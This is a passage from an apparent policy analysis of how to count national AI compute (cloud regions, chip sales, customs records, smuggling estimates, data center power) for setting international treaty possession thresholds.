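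For a possession trigger, the host rule still seems the better choice, combined with a duty on owner states to hand over their companies' records. It covers more states because it includes those that own little of the compute on their territory. Counting by owner would shorten the list, though probably not to the United States and China alone. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, and some of these countries would presumably stay on an owner list if the threshold were low.

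### Largest cluster or national total

A possession threshold can apply to a state's largest cluster or to the national total of all the compute it holds. If both rules use the same number, the national-total rule covers every state that the cluster rule covers, and usually some more.

A cluster rule suits a treaty concerned mainly with one very large training run. It also means less work for inspectors, who can ignore small sites. But a state can hold a great deal of computing power in clusters that are each below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100e is enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A state could split that million into thirty clusters of about 33,000, all under a cluster threshold of 50,000. A threshold based on the national total would cover them only if somebody had found all thirty sites and added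 them up.

The Emirati campus may become a real example. Officials began to revise the plan after Iran attacked Gulf states in 2026 and damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Four sources told Reuters that the five-gigawatt project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, although the first phase should go ahead on the original site. G42 says that work is progressing as planned. Five gigawatts in one place could power about 4.2 million H100s. If the same hardware were split between one site of a gigawatt and eight of half a gigawatt, the largest site would have about 830,000 and the others about 420,000 each. A threshold of a million per cluster would cover the single campus but none of the dispersed sites, unless the treaty counted linked sites together. The national total would be 4.2 million either way. Since the stated reason for dispersal is missile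 defense, inspectors could not treat a scattered layout as evidence of evasion.

A treaty could also combine the two measures. It could require declarations from states whose national total exceeds one threshold, then limit inspections to clusters above a second, lower threshold.

### Whether the European Union counts once

Treating the European Union as one party would greatly change the totals counted against a threshold. Its members together host 27 of the AI regions in the census, one more than the United States. If five members had 30,000 H100e each, none would reach a threshold of 100,000 alone, but their combined 150,000 would exceed it. Ownership would also be classified differently, since a French company's data center in Poland is foreign-owned if the two countries count separately and domestic if they count as one.

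One argument for counting the European Union as one party is that the AI Act already sets common rules for large models. Doing so would also stop an operator from spreading its chips over several member states to keep each below a national threshold. But a member with only a few hundred chips would become part of an inspected party because of its neighbors' holdings. The drafters could avoid that by applying the threshold to the Union's total and limiting visits to clusters above a set size. If the threshold applies to individual clusters instead, the choice rarely matters, because a large site in Germany crosses it whether it counts as German or European. The exception is where the treaty treats linked sites in different countries as one cluster.

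## Counting from public cloud regions

If clusters count toward the total of the state where they are located, an analyst needs to know where the chips are. Cloud providers publish some of this information because they have to tell customers which AI chips they can rent in each place. Anyone can read these catalogues, so analysts can use them to map AI hardware by country with little effort.

The analyst lists each provider's regions, records which chips customers can rent in each, grades each region by its best chip even if it also offers older ones, and counts the regions in each country. For example, a project page of the Oxford Internet Institute places Amazon's P4d machines, which hold eight Nvidia A100 chips each, in Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Seoul, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Dublin. That gives seven A100 regions in five countries.

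### The census of 2023

Lehdonvirta and colleagues took the first such census in October 2023, using the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the five Nvidia chips they looked for: the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020, the H100 of 2023, and the A800 and H800, which Nvidia introduced to get around US export limits on China. No provider offered the A800 or H800.

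They treated the A100 and H100 as suited to developing models and the V100 as better suited to running finished ones. Seventeen countries had at least one region with the newer chips, a group they called the Compute North. Thirteen had only V100s and made up the Compute South. The rest of the world was the Compute Desert, which included Norway, Belgium, Qatar and six other countries that had cloud regions but none of the five chips. Hong Kong counts as a country here, partly because providers list it separately from mainland China.

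Experts interviewed for the study suggested why older chips had spread further than new ones. Developers can usually send a training job to a distant region without losing much performance, so providers gather their best chips in a few places. A voice assistant works badly if the server is far from the user, so chips for running models end up closer to customers. If this explanation is right, a low threshold will probably bring in more countries over time, while a high one may keep covering the same few.

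### Later counts, and the figure of 32 countries

*Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method for the OECD. The results that the OECD reports alongside it come from the 2023 census, so they are not a second measurement. They show 13 member countries with chips suited to training and four more (Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey) with chips suited only to running models. The 13 are the Compute North without China, Hong Kong, India and Singapore, which are not OECD members. The number 101 appears again, but here it is the number of cloud regions in OECD countries, with or without AI chips.

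Hawkins and colleagues repeated the count with data from the end of 2024 and added three European providers. They counted 225 cloud regions, including the 132 AI regions mentioned earlier. ITPro reports that 24 of the 33 host countries had chips suited to training and the other nine could only run models.

Some sources give a figure of 32 countries. It comes from a 2025 New York Times article by Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur, which the NZ Herald reprinted. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, repeats it in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Satariano and Mozur were describing the same census, and they don't explain the difference. They may have counted Hong Kong as part of China, which would remove exactly one country, but this is a guess.

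Between the two censuses, the number of countries rose from 30 to 33, and the number with training-grade chips rose from 17 to 24. Some of this is probably real growth, but the later census also covered more providers and included chips from makers other than Nvidia, which could have added countries where nobody had installed anything new. Some countries also dropped out. In 2023, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s, but by the end of 2024 Brazil was the only South American country left. Since the total rose by three despite those three losses, at least six countries must have joined. Providers may have retired the old machines in the three countries that dropped out, or Hawkins and colleagues may have applied a different list of chips.

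### The OECD's automated dataset

The OECD now collects the data automatically through cloud providers' APIs. It counts availability zones, the smaller units that make up a region. One region can contain several zones, so the new totals are not comparable with the old ones.

The dataset covers Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Exoscale. The OECD plans to add others, such as Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. Both earlier censuses included Huawei. Until the OECD adds it to this dataset, a country whose only AI region belongs to Huawei will appear to have none.

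The OECD sorts chips into four tiers. Tier 1 chips can train models, fine-tune them (further train an existing model) and run them. Tier 2 chips can fine-tune and run models, Tier 3 chips can only run them, and Tier 4 chips are not useful for AI. Each zone takes the tier of its best chip, so a single type of Tier 1 machine puts the whole zone in Tier 1.

Results for a country appear as the share of its zones in each tier, and readers can explore the data on the OECD's *AI Compute* page. These shares are a poor guide to which countries would be inspected, because a country with one zone that offers A100s scores 100 per cent in Tier 1, while a country with ten such zones and ten ordinary ones scores 50 per cent.

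### Which chips count as training-grade

Lehdonvirta and colleagues published their 2023 results by country and by chip, so readers can move the cutoff between chips and see which countries change groups.

| Weakest chip that qualifies | Countries | Countries added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2 | Netherlands, United States |
| A100 | 17 | Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom |
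| V100 | 30 | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
| None (any cloud region) | 39 | Bahrain, Belgium, Finland, Norway, Philippines, Poland, Qatar, Spain, United Arab Emirates |

If the standard had required an H100, only two of the 17 training-grade countries would have qualified, and China would not have been one of them. The H100 was new in October 2023, so that list would have gone out of date quickly. But keeping an old chip as the standard hides large differences in speed. The OECD still puts the A100 in Tier 1 with Nvidia's B300, which is more than seven times as fast, so a country can reach the top tier with either.

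Near the boundary between Tiers 1 and 2, the tiers don't follow speed. Nvidia rates the A40, a Tier 1 chip, at about 150 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the A30, a Tier 2 chip, at 165 trillion. The A40 has twice the memory, which matters for training large models, so the OECD's order is defensible. Under a treaty that counts in H100e, the A30 would rank above the A40. The OECD also lists Google's TPU v3 twice, once in Tier 1 and once lower down.

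The boundary between Tier 2 and Tier 3 matters more for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Their definition of training includes fine-tuning, and the OECD considers the V100 capable of it. Sixteen machines with eight V100s each, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would reach the approval threshold of 10²² operations in about 18 days. So the draft could require approval for training in all 13 countries of the Compute South, although the census classed their chips as better suited to running models.

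### Presence without quantity

None of these counts includes the number of chips in a region. According to *SageServe* (2025), which describes Microsoft's cloud, each machine holds eight V100, A100 or H100 cards, and a region may have thousands of machines. In 16-bit arithmetic, an A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, and a V100 about an eighth as fast. One entry in the census could therefore stand for a single machine with eight V100s (about 1 H100e) or for 2,000 machines with eight H100s each (16,000 H100e).

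The experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought the differences were large. They said chips are so scarce in some regions that only a few customers can rent them, or that only small models can be trained in a reasonable time. They also expected American regions to have more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere.

Other data support that expectation. The United States had a fifth of the AI regions in the later census, but 67 per cent of the power capacity of the AI-oriented data centers that *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified worldwide for 2024. China had nearly as many AI regions as the United States, but Epoch AI put the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about three-quarters in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15 per cent.

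The catalogues leave out some very large clusters. In early 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of investing in 340,000 H100s and A100s for the company's private clusters. Finland scored zero in 2023 although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD chips, or roughly 4,600 H100e at their rated speed.

Counting cloud regions also misses smuggled chips. TIME pointed out that the absence of H100 regions in China means only that cloud companies report no H100s there. One expert in the 2023 study argued that smuggled chips would go into private clusters, because a public cloud provider that openly broke the export rules would risk its legal business with Nvidia.

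The smaller clouds that the censuses omit matter a good deal at low thresholds. Satariano and Mozur describe Cassava, an African technology company that was buying hundreds of Nvidia chips for a data center due to open in mid-2025. A few hundred recent chips would far exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100e.

This blind spot is probably growing, since governments are paying for more computing of their own. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, covers 185 government-backed AI projects, 59 per cent of them for infrastructure. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Only some will run on the big providers' clouds and so appear in a census. The dataset of Richardson and colleagues covers 123 countries, nearly four times as many as have a known AI cloud region, though many of the projects in it have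 nothing to do with AI.

### Thresholds that a region count can inform

At very low thresholds, the presence of a public cloud region with AI chips is almost enough to show that a country has a cluster above the limit. To exceed 16 H100e, a provider needs three eight-card machines with H100s, seven with A100s or sixteen with V100s. A company that advertises AI machines to the public in a region very likely has more than that. The 33 countries in the later census are therefore a reasonable lower bound on the number of states with a cluster above the draft treaty's limit. The inference is more reliable for the 24 countries with training-grade chips than for the nine with weaker ones, where a small region might fall short.

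At 758 H100e, the threshold in the US export rule of November 2026, a provider would need 95 machines with H100s or about 750 with V100s. Some regions certainly have that many, but the catalogues don't show which. At 10,000 H100e, a provider would need 1,250 machines with H100s or nearly 10,000 with V100s, and the count of regions is almost useless for judging whether it has them. Having more regions is weak evidence of having more chips, because five small regions can hold fewer chips than one large one.

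A country may also be above the threshold even if none of its public cloud regions has any of the five chips. This was true of the United Arab Emirates' three regions in October 2023, but the two buildings since completed in Abu Dhabi have enough power for about 167,000 H100e.

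## Counting from chip sales, ownership and customs records

Chip sales data provide the quantities missing from cloud catalogues. Epoch AI has tried to link those quantities to places using three open datasets. Its sales dataset estimates how many chips exist, its owners dataset divides them among companies, and its imports dataset, released only in October 2026, uses customs records to estimate which countries they went to.

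### From revenue to a number of chips

For Nvidia, the largest seller, the estimate is a division:

*chips of one model = revenue from AI hardware × that model's share of it ÷ average price*

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter and comments in some detail on how it splits between chip models. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) collects chip prices from press and analysts' reports. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, its newest generation of chips at the time. Dividing that by a price of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip gives 260,000 to 330,000 chips, or roughly 650,000 to 830,000 H100e.

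Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the older Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Since a Blackwell is about 2.5 times as fast as a Hopper, the model's total was around 850,000 H100e, or 7 per cent, below Huang's, which is close for an estimate built from earnings calls and press reports.

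Chips from the other designers are harder to count. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has, so You and colleagues start from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and subtract what Broadcom's other customers spent. They divide the remainder by an estimated price per chip, based on production costs and an assumed profit margin of about 60 per cent. In January 2026 they revised the margins and the timing of new models, which raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36 per cent but the number of chips by only 5 per cent. For Amazon, they start from 1.3 million Trainium2 chips (Amazon's own design) at two large data centers that serve Anthropic, judge that these are about half of the total, and settle on 2.5 million. For Huawei, they combine outside estimates, which for 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000.

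Most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals in the sales dataset span a factor of two, according to Epoch AI. The effect of an error on a list of states depends on whose chips were miscounted. An error in the TPU estimate would almost entirely affect Google's total, and so mostly that of the United States, which would stay on the list after any plausible correction. Nvidia's chips are sold so widely that an error in its sales estimate would change the totals for nearly every country and could move several across a fixed threshold at once.

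### Dividing the total among owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns the chips to buyers using vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates and reports of large purchases. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100e, almost 4 million of them in TPUs (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million).

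Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holding at roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100e. Stanford HAI's series gives 17.1 million, but its last quarter looked incomplete, so 20 million is probably the better round number for the end of 2025.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, or about a million H100e, less than any one of the leading American cloud companies. The remaining 24 per cent, nearly 5 million H100e, belongs to xAI, smaller cloud companies and a residual group called "Other". Counting by owner under a treaty would require knowing who is in that group. The dataset names American companies and one Chinese category, so the remainder includes any French, Saudi or Korean owners without identifying them.

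The dataset credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and it treats joint ownership informally. It does not track where chips are located. Epoch AI considers it likely that most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China, but the big American companies often build abroad, so their 71 per cent share cannot be taken as the share located in the United States.

### Placing chips with customs records

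Most countries make no AI chips, and even the United States imports many of the chips its own companies design. Nearly every chip therefore crosses a border on its way to a data center, usually inside a server, and a customs officer records it. In principle, chips can be counted by host state by taking a country's imports, subtracting its re-exports, and adding the chips it makes for its own use.

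The imports dataset combines customs records from around the world with figures on domestic production. Its main result, reported in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent.

Applied to 20 million H100e, those shares give the United States about 14.4 million, China 2 million and everyone else 3.6 million. The conversion is rough, because the shares run to autumn 2026 and the total stops at the end of 2025. By this estimate, at most three states besides the United States and China could have held a million H100e each, and at most 36 could have held 100,000 each. The world total alone would have allowed 20 and 200 states in all. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity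 recently grew about 2.6-fold in a year, so the stock probably doubled between the end of 2025 and autumn 2026. If the shares stayed the same, that would raise the limits for states besides the United States and China to seven and 72.

Without the domestic figures, the count for China would be far too low. You et al. estimate that Huawei produced 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025, together about a third of the 2 million. Customs offices outside China would have no record of those chips as finished products. The gap may shrink in relative terms, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

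### What trade codes hide

Customs officers classify goods by standard product codes, none of which is specific to AI chips. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses two codes as stand-ins, one for processors and controllers of every kind and one for a broad group of computing machines that includes servers. World imports under the processor code came to $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware over roughly the same period was $38.9 billion, so even if every Nvidia chip had traveled under that code, about seven-eighths of the trade would have been other goods. Imports under the server code came to $35 billion, less than Nvidia's revenue, so many AI servers must have crossed borders under other codes.

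Ranking countries by these raw totals is misleading. Hong Kong came first in 2023 with 20.2 per cent of processor imports, while the United States had 4.9 per cent. Hong Kong is a trading hub that re-exports most of its imports, and American buyers probably receive much of their AI hardware as complete servers, which fall under a different customs code. Analysts can subtract re-exports only if the hub has recorded them properly.

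Even a perfect customs record would measure AI imports in dollars, and the price of computing power varies widely between chips. Google pays about $12,000 for a TPUv7, or $5,200 per H100e, by the median estimate of You and colleagues. An H100 cost around $26,000 in 2025. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, cost about $12,000 in 2024 but does only 15 per cent as many operations a second as an H100, so its buyers paid some $80,000 per H100e. A billion dollars of imports could therefore be about 190,000 H100e if it were all TPUv7s, or 12,500 if it were all H20s. Customs figures are of little use for a national total until an analyst has estimated the mix of chips.

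### Chips that are not running

Chips are sold before they are running in a cluster. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months after the hardware arrives. This lag matters more when the stock of chips is growing faster. At 2.6-fold growth a year, a three-month lag would mean that about a fifth of all chips ever delivered were not yet running.

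For a single place the gap can be much wider. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. An H200 has more memory than an H100 and about the same speed, so the stockpile amounts to about 600,000 H100e. If a treaty counted Hong Kong separately and included chips in storage, Hong Kong would exceed every possession threshold that any government or draft treaty has proposed, even though none of those chips were in use. If the treaty counted only installed chips, the stockpile would not count toward any state's total, but it could be added to China's within months.

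Chip retirement is a smaller problem for the world total. Epoch AI does not subtract scrapped chips, reasoning that the last two years of sales make up most of the stock. That reasoning is weaker for countries that have bought few chips in that time. The Nvidia data also begin in 2022, while the V100s that put 13 countries on the 2023 cloud map date from 2017 onward, so most of them were probably sold too early to be counted. A country could have a few hundred V100s, enough to pass the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100e, and appear in the import figures to have almost no chips.

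### Smuggled chips

Chips that reached China in violation of US export controls are already included in the world total, because Nvidia recorded the revenue from their sale. Correcting for them moves chips from one country's count to another's.

Epoch AI's median estimate for these chips through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, about a third of all the compute in China, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, which explains the lower end of the range. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites another estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 alone.

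The range is wide because the undetected share is a guess. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology whom Tavenner interviewed, says it matters a lot whether 50 or 90 per cent stays hidden. With 300,000 H100e documented, the total would be 600,000 at 50 per cent and 3 million at 90 per cent. Epoch AI's upper figure of 1.6 million would mean that about 80 per cent is hidden.

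Documented smuggled chips equal roughly a quarter of the chips China bought legally or made itself, which implies that the legal and domestic chips total about 1.2 million H100e. Smuggling raises China's total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million H100e, but China would be above every proposed trigger even without it.

Smuggling could change whether a country on the route appears to exceed the threshold. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100e at the price of H100s, or up to 180,000 at the price of newer Blackwell racks. Two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as one country attributing goods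 to a third, so the mismatch is only suggestive. But if the servers did go to China, an analyst who relied on Malaysia's export records would wrongly count them in Malaysia's total, and that error alone could put Malaysia over a threshold of 50,000 or 100,000 H100e.

### Why China's share ranges from 5 to 15 per cent

Besides the 5 per cent from the owners dataset and the 10 per cent from customs records, there are two other published figures for China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 15 per cent, based on a list of known GPU clusters. *Compute Power by Geography*, an anonymous web page from Visuals for Humans, gives 10.8 per cent, based on 482 clusters from the same list.

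| China's share | Date | Basis | Attribution | Smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Chips sold, by 8-bit speed | Owner | Left out |
| About 10% | 2022 to autumn 2026 | Imports plus domestic production | Host | Probably included in part |
| 10.8% | Clusters up to 2025 | Known clusters, by 16-bit speed | Host | Only in known clusters |
| 15% | May 2025 | Known clusters, by peak speed | Host | Only in known clusters |

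Smuggling could explain most of the gap between the two lower figures. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e to the roughly one million that Chinese companies own would raise their share of a 20-million total from 5 per cent to between 8 and 9 per cent. The low estimate of smuggling would give about 7 per cent and the high one 13, so this uncertainty alone covers most of the range in the table. The customs figure probably includes some of these chips, because China's customs office recorded the servers from Malaysia that Malaysia did not record sending.

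The date of the count also matters. China's share of chips sold has fallen over time, and official exports of the H20 stopped in the spring of 2025 while American companies kept building, so a count in May 2025 should give China a higher share than one at the end of the year. The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit speed explains little of the difference between the figures. Counting by owner rather than by host also makes little difference if Chinese companies keep most of their chips in China. Counting by user would raise China's share, which in all four figures excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

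The 15 per cent also depends on which clusters researchers have found. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch AI's cluster data and treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. But the list also omits many American clusters, and if it omits proportionally more of those, China's true share is below 15 per cent. It is unclear why the web page gives only 10.8 per cent from the same list. The page may use a later version, and it excludes clusters without a confirmed location or speed.

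The customs figure is the best of the four for a count by host state because it includes Chinese production and does not depend on anyone having found the data centers. A reasonable central estimate for China is about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, though the true number could be much higher or lower.

Five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's compute, and 72 per cent of the world's compute has gone to the United States. The American share is 75 per cent in the cluster list, or 77.6 per cent on the web page. The first two figures are close partly by chance, because the 71 per cent includes the five companies' data centers in other countries and leaves out all other American owners, such as xAI and CoreWeave.

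The customs figure also raises the share of the world's computing power that Washington could reach. Richardson and colleagues estimated that share at about 76 per cent, assuming that 54 per cent was on American soil. With 72 per cent on American soil, the same calculation gives 85 per cent. This is only an approximation, but it suggests that a treaty counting by host *or* owner would assign the United States roughly that share of the world's AI compute.

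## Counting from lists of facilities and their power supply

Customs records can show that servers entered Malaysia, but not whether they went into one building or thirty. Inspectors would need to know that to apply a per-cluster threshold, and they need an address in any case. Some researchers have therefore searched for data centers in news reports, building permits and satellite photographs, then estimated how many chips each site holds, usually from the electricity it can use.

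### Finding a site

The search for a data center usually starts with something a company or newspaper has published. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, scanned satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park, they also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers by chance.

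From above, an AI data center looks much like a warehouse, except for its cooling units, rows of backup generators and the substation that connects it to the grid. The chips produce so much heat that the cooling units, which have large fans, usually have to stand outside or on the roof. Permits add detail where local governments publish them. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American owner normally has to apply for a permit, and the application gives the number and size of the generators. Their combined output is often close to the site's peak demand, though less reliably so at the largest sites.

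The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by a trained imagery analyst who contributed to Epoch AI's list, is more skeptical about discovery. It considers satellite images good for following construction at a known site but poor for finding an unknown one, because the buildings are so generic. The images can't show the chips under a finished roof, and the substation may also be indoors in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates. A small data center may occupy part of an ordinary commercial building.

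### From megawatts to chips

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the size of a data center's cooling equipment indicates how much computing goes on inside. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its fans and floor area, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure.

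After a small correction for heat from lights and power supplies, the cooling capacity gives the IT power, which is the electricity available to the computers and their network. The number of chips follows from

*chips = IT power / (power of one chip × overhead)*

where the overhead covers each chip's share of the rest of the server and the network.

At a flat 1.2 kilowatts per H100, the 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE's first two buildings could power about 167,000 H100e. The formula gives a closer estimate. Some of the power runs the cooling, and Epoch AI assumes by default that a site's total power is 1.2 times its IT power if a large cloud company runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. The IT power here would therefore be 200 / 1.4, or 143 megawatts. Nvidia's GB200s are rated at 1,200 watts per GPU, or about 2.1 kilowatts with an overhead of 1.74. If the owner installs them, the buildings could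 run about 68,000 GPUs, which at 2.5 H100e each is 170,000 H100e.

Other reasonable assumptions change the result substantially. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses an overhead of 2.03 for it, so the same buildings could run about 100,000 H100s, putting the UAE right at a threshold of 100,000. Owners also differ in what they mean by a site's power. If the 200 megawatts is IT power alone, the GB200 estimate rises to 240,000 H100e.

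To count chips, an analyst has to know their type as well as the site's power in megawatts. If nobody has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time, but occasionally the error is much larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Power is even harder to estimate for standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. One such data center can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

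### Clusters known from public reports

Before anyone systematically measured cooling towers, researchers counted the clusters that owners had announced. Epoch AI's GPU clusters dataset began this way, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* explains the method. The researchers ran automated Google searches, used a language model to extract cluster names and chip counts from the articles, and checked existing lists of supercomputers. They then looked up each system by hand. They included only systems on a single campus that, when they opened, had at least 1 per cent of the speed of the world's leading system. By March 2025 that minimum was about 2,000 H100e, so the dataset isn't useful for much lower thresholds.

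The list had 825 entries. The researchers excluded 113 planned systems, 92 possible duplicates and various others from their analysis, which left 470. Operating clusters came to 850,000 H100e in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. These clusters made up only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, so the true figures were probably five to ten times as high.

Epoch AI also gave shares for May 2025 of 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, which don't match those totals. If 850,000 H100e is 75 per cent of the total, 110,000 is about 10 per cent. The figures differ because the researchers calculated the shares from 16-bit speeds and the H100e totals mostly from 8-bit speeds, at which many of the chips in China presumably do worse against an H100. At 16 bits, China's known clusters would total about 190,000 H100e. The precision a treaty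 specifies could therefore change the total for a country with older or domestically made chips by more than half.

Coverage was also very uneven. The dataset included 43 per cent of Meta's estimated capacity, 10 per cent of Amazon's and none of Apple's. It included at least a fifth of all H100s but only about 2 per cent of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China, which suggests that it understates China's share. But a market-research estimate of China's total computing power implies that the dataset covered 10 to 20 per cent of it, about the same as for the world. With so few systems in the data, one large addition could shift the shares noticeably. China's share appeared to reach 40 per cent at the start of 2022, but the researchers don't know whether it really did.

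### The AI Data Centers explorer

Epoch AI's newer dataset lists fewer places but examines them much more closely. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented it with 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 2.5 million H100e, or roughly 15 per cent of what chipmakers had delivered by then. In September 2026 the dataset covered 86 sites and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. By early December it covered 99 sites and an estimated 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

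Most of the sites are American. Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each, according to Epoch AI. The five largest by computing power are all in the United States, led by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis with 1.475 million H100e. American sites are so prominent partly because Epoch started with them and relies on permits, which many other countries don't put online. To compensate, Epoch now includes smaller sites abroad than it does in the United States.

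The foreign entries matter most for a list of inspected states, because no plausible correction would remove the United States. In late November, Epoch AI ranked one of them, DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, fifth in the world by power, with 473 megawatts of IT power. That could run about 330,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 570,000 H100s. If the capacity is in use, this site alone puts Malaysia over nearly every proposed possession trigger, at least under a host rule.

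Epoch AI's explorer counts buildings as one "data center" if they share an owner or operator and stand less than about 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network joins them. A treaty that defines a cluster as networked chips might therefore count some of these data centers as several clusters.

### Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a Chinese campus in Inner Mongolia building by building. Workers began clearing land for three zones in October 2023. Only two later got the heavy cooling that AI chips need, so Epoch AI leaves out the third. The first building was running by June 2025, which Epoch AI inferred from a colored smear over some of its fans in satellite images. Turning blades produce this smear because the camera records different colors at slightly different moments. In March 2026 another building had its cooling towers, but no vapor was rising from them and a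 crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch AI did not count it. It added the building in May, when the fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

After a third building opened at Horinger in August, the estimate for the site reached 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI put that at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Within weeks it raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by a third, which lowered that figure to about 5.5 per cent. Horinger is about as large as the world's largest site was in August 2024. A fourth building, which Epoch AI expects to open around 22 December 2026, would bring it to 104,000 H100e.

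Horinger also shows why a treaty shouldn't set its threshold in megawatts. The Huawei Ascend chips there need about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, while the chips at Colossus 2 in Memphis need 0.84. A limit of 100 megawatts of IT power would allow about 48,000 H100e at Horinger and 118,000 at Colossus 2.

### Why general data-center statistics mislead

The United States leads in AI data centers, but the figure that Stanford HAI's chapter summary presents under that claim, 5,427, is a count of American data centers of all kinds. It doesn't support the claim, because most data centers hold no AI chips. The explorer finds nearly half of the world's AI compute in 99 sites.

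A national total in megawatts has the same fault, even though megawatts reflect size. The World Bank's *Compute* breaks down the world's co-location capacity by income group. (Co-location data centers rent space and power to customers who bring their own servers.) In June 2025, high-income countries had 77 per cent of the megawatts, upper-middle-income countries 18 per cent, lower-middle-income countries 5 per cent and low-income countries less than 0.1 per cent.

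Applied to a world stock of 20 million H100e, those shares would give lower-middle-income countries a million and low-income countries up to 20,000. The second figure is more than a thousand times the draft treaty's limit of 16, but it doesn't show that any low-income country would need inspectors, because all of the megawatts counted there might power ordinary servers. The figures also cover whole income groups, which can differ widely within themselves. The upper-middle-income group includes China and Malaysia, along with dozens of countries that may have almost no AI chips.

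Co-location figures can also understate a country's share, because they leave out most of the campuses that companies such as Google and Meta build for themselves. The United States has 26 per cent of the world's co-location data centers and nearly 40 per cent of their megawatts, but about 72 per cent of AI compute by the customs estimate. The World Bank warns that data on who owns AI chips are scarce, and it calls its findings "just indicative" and does not present its shares as a measure of those chips.

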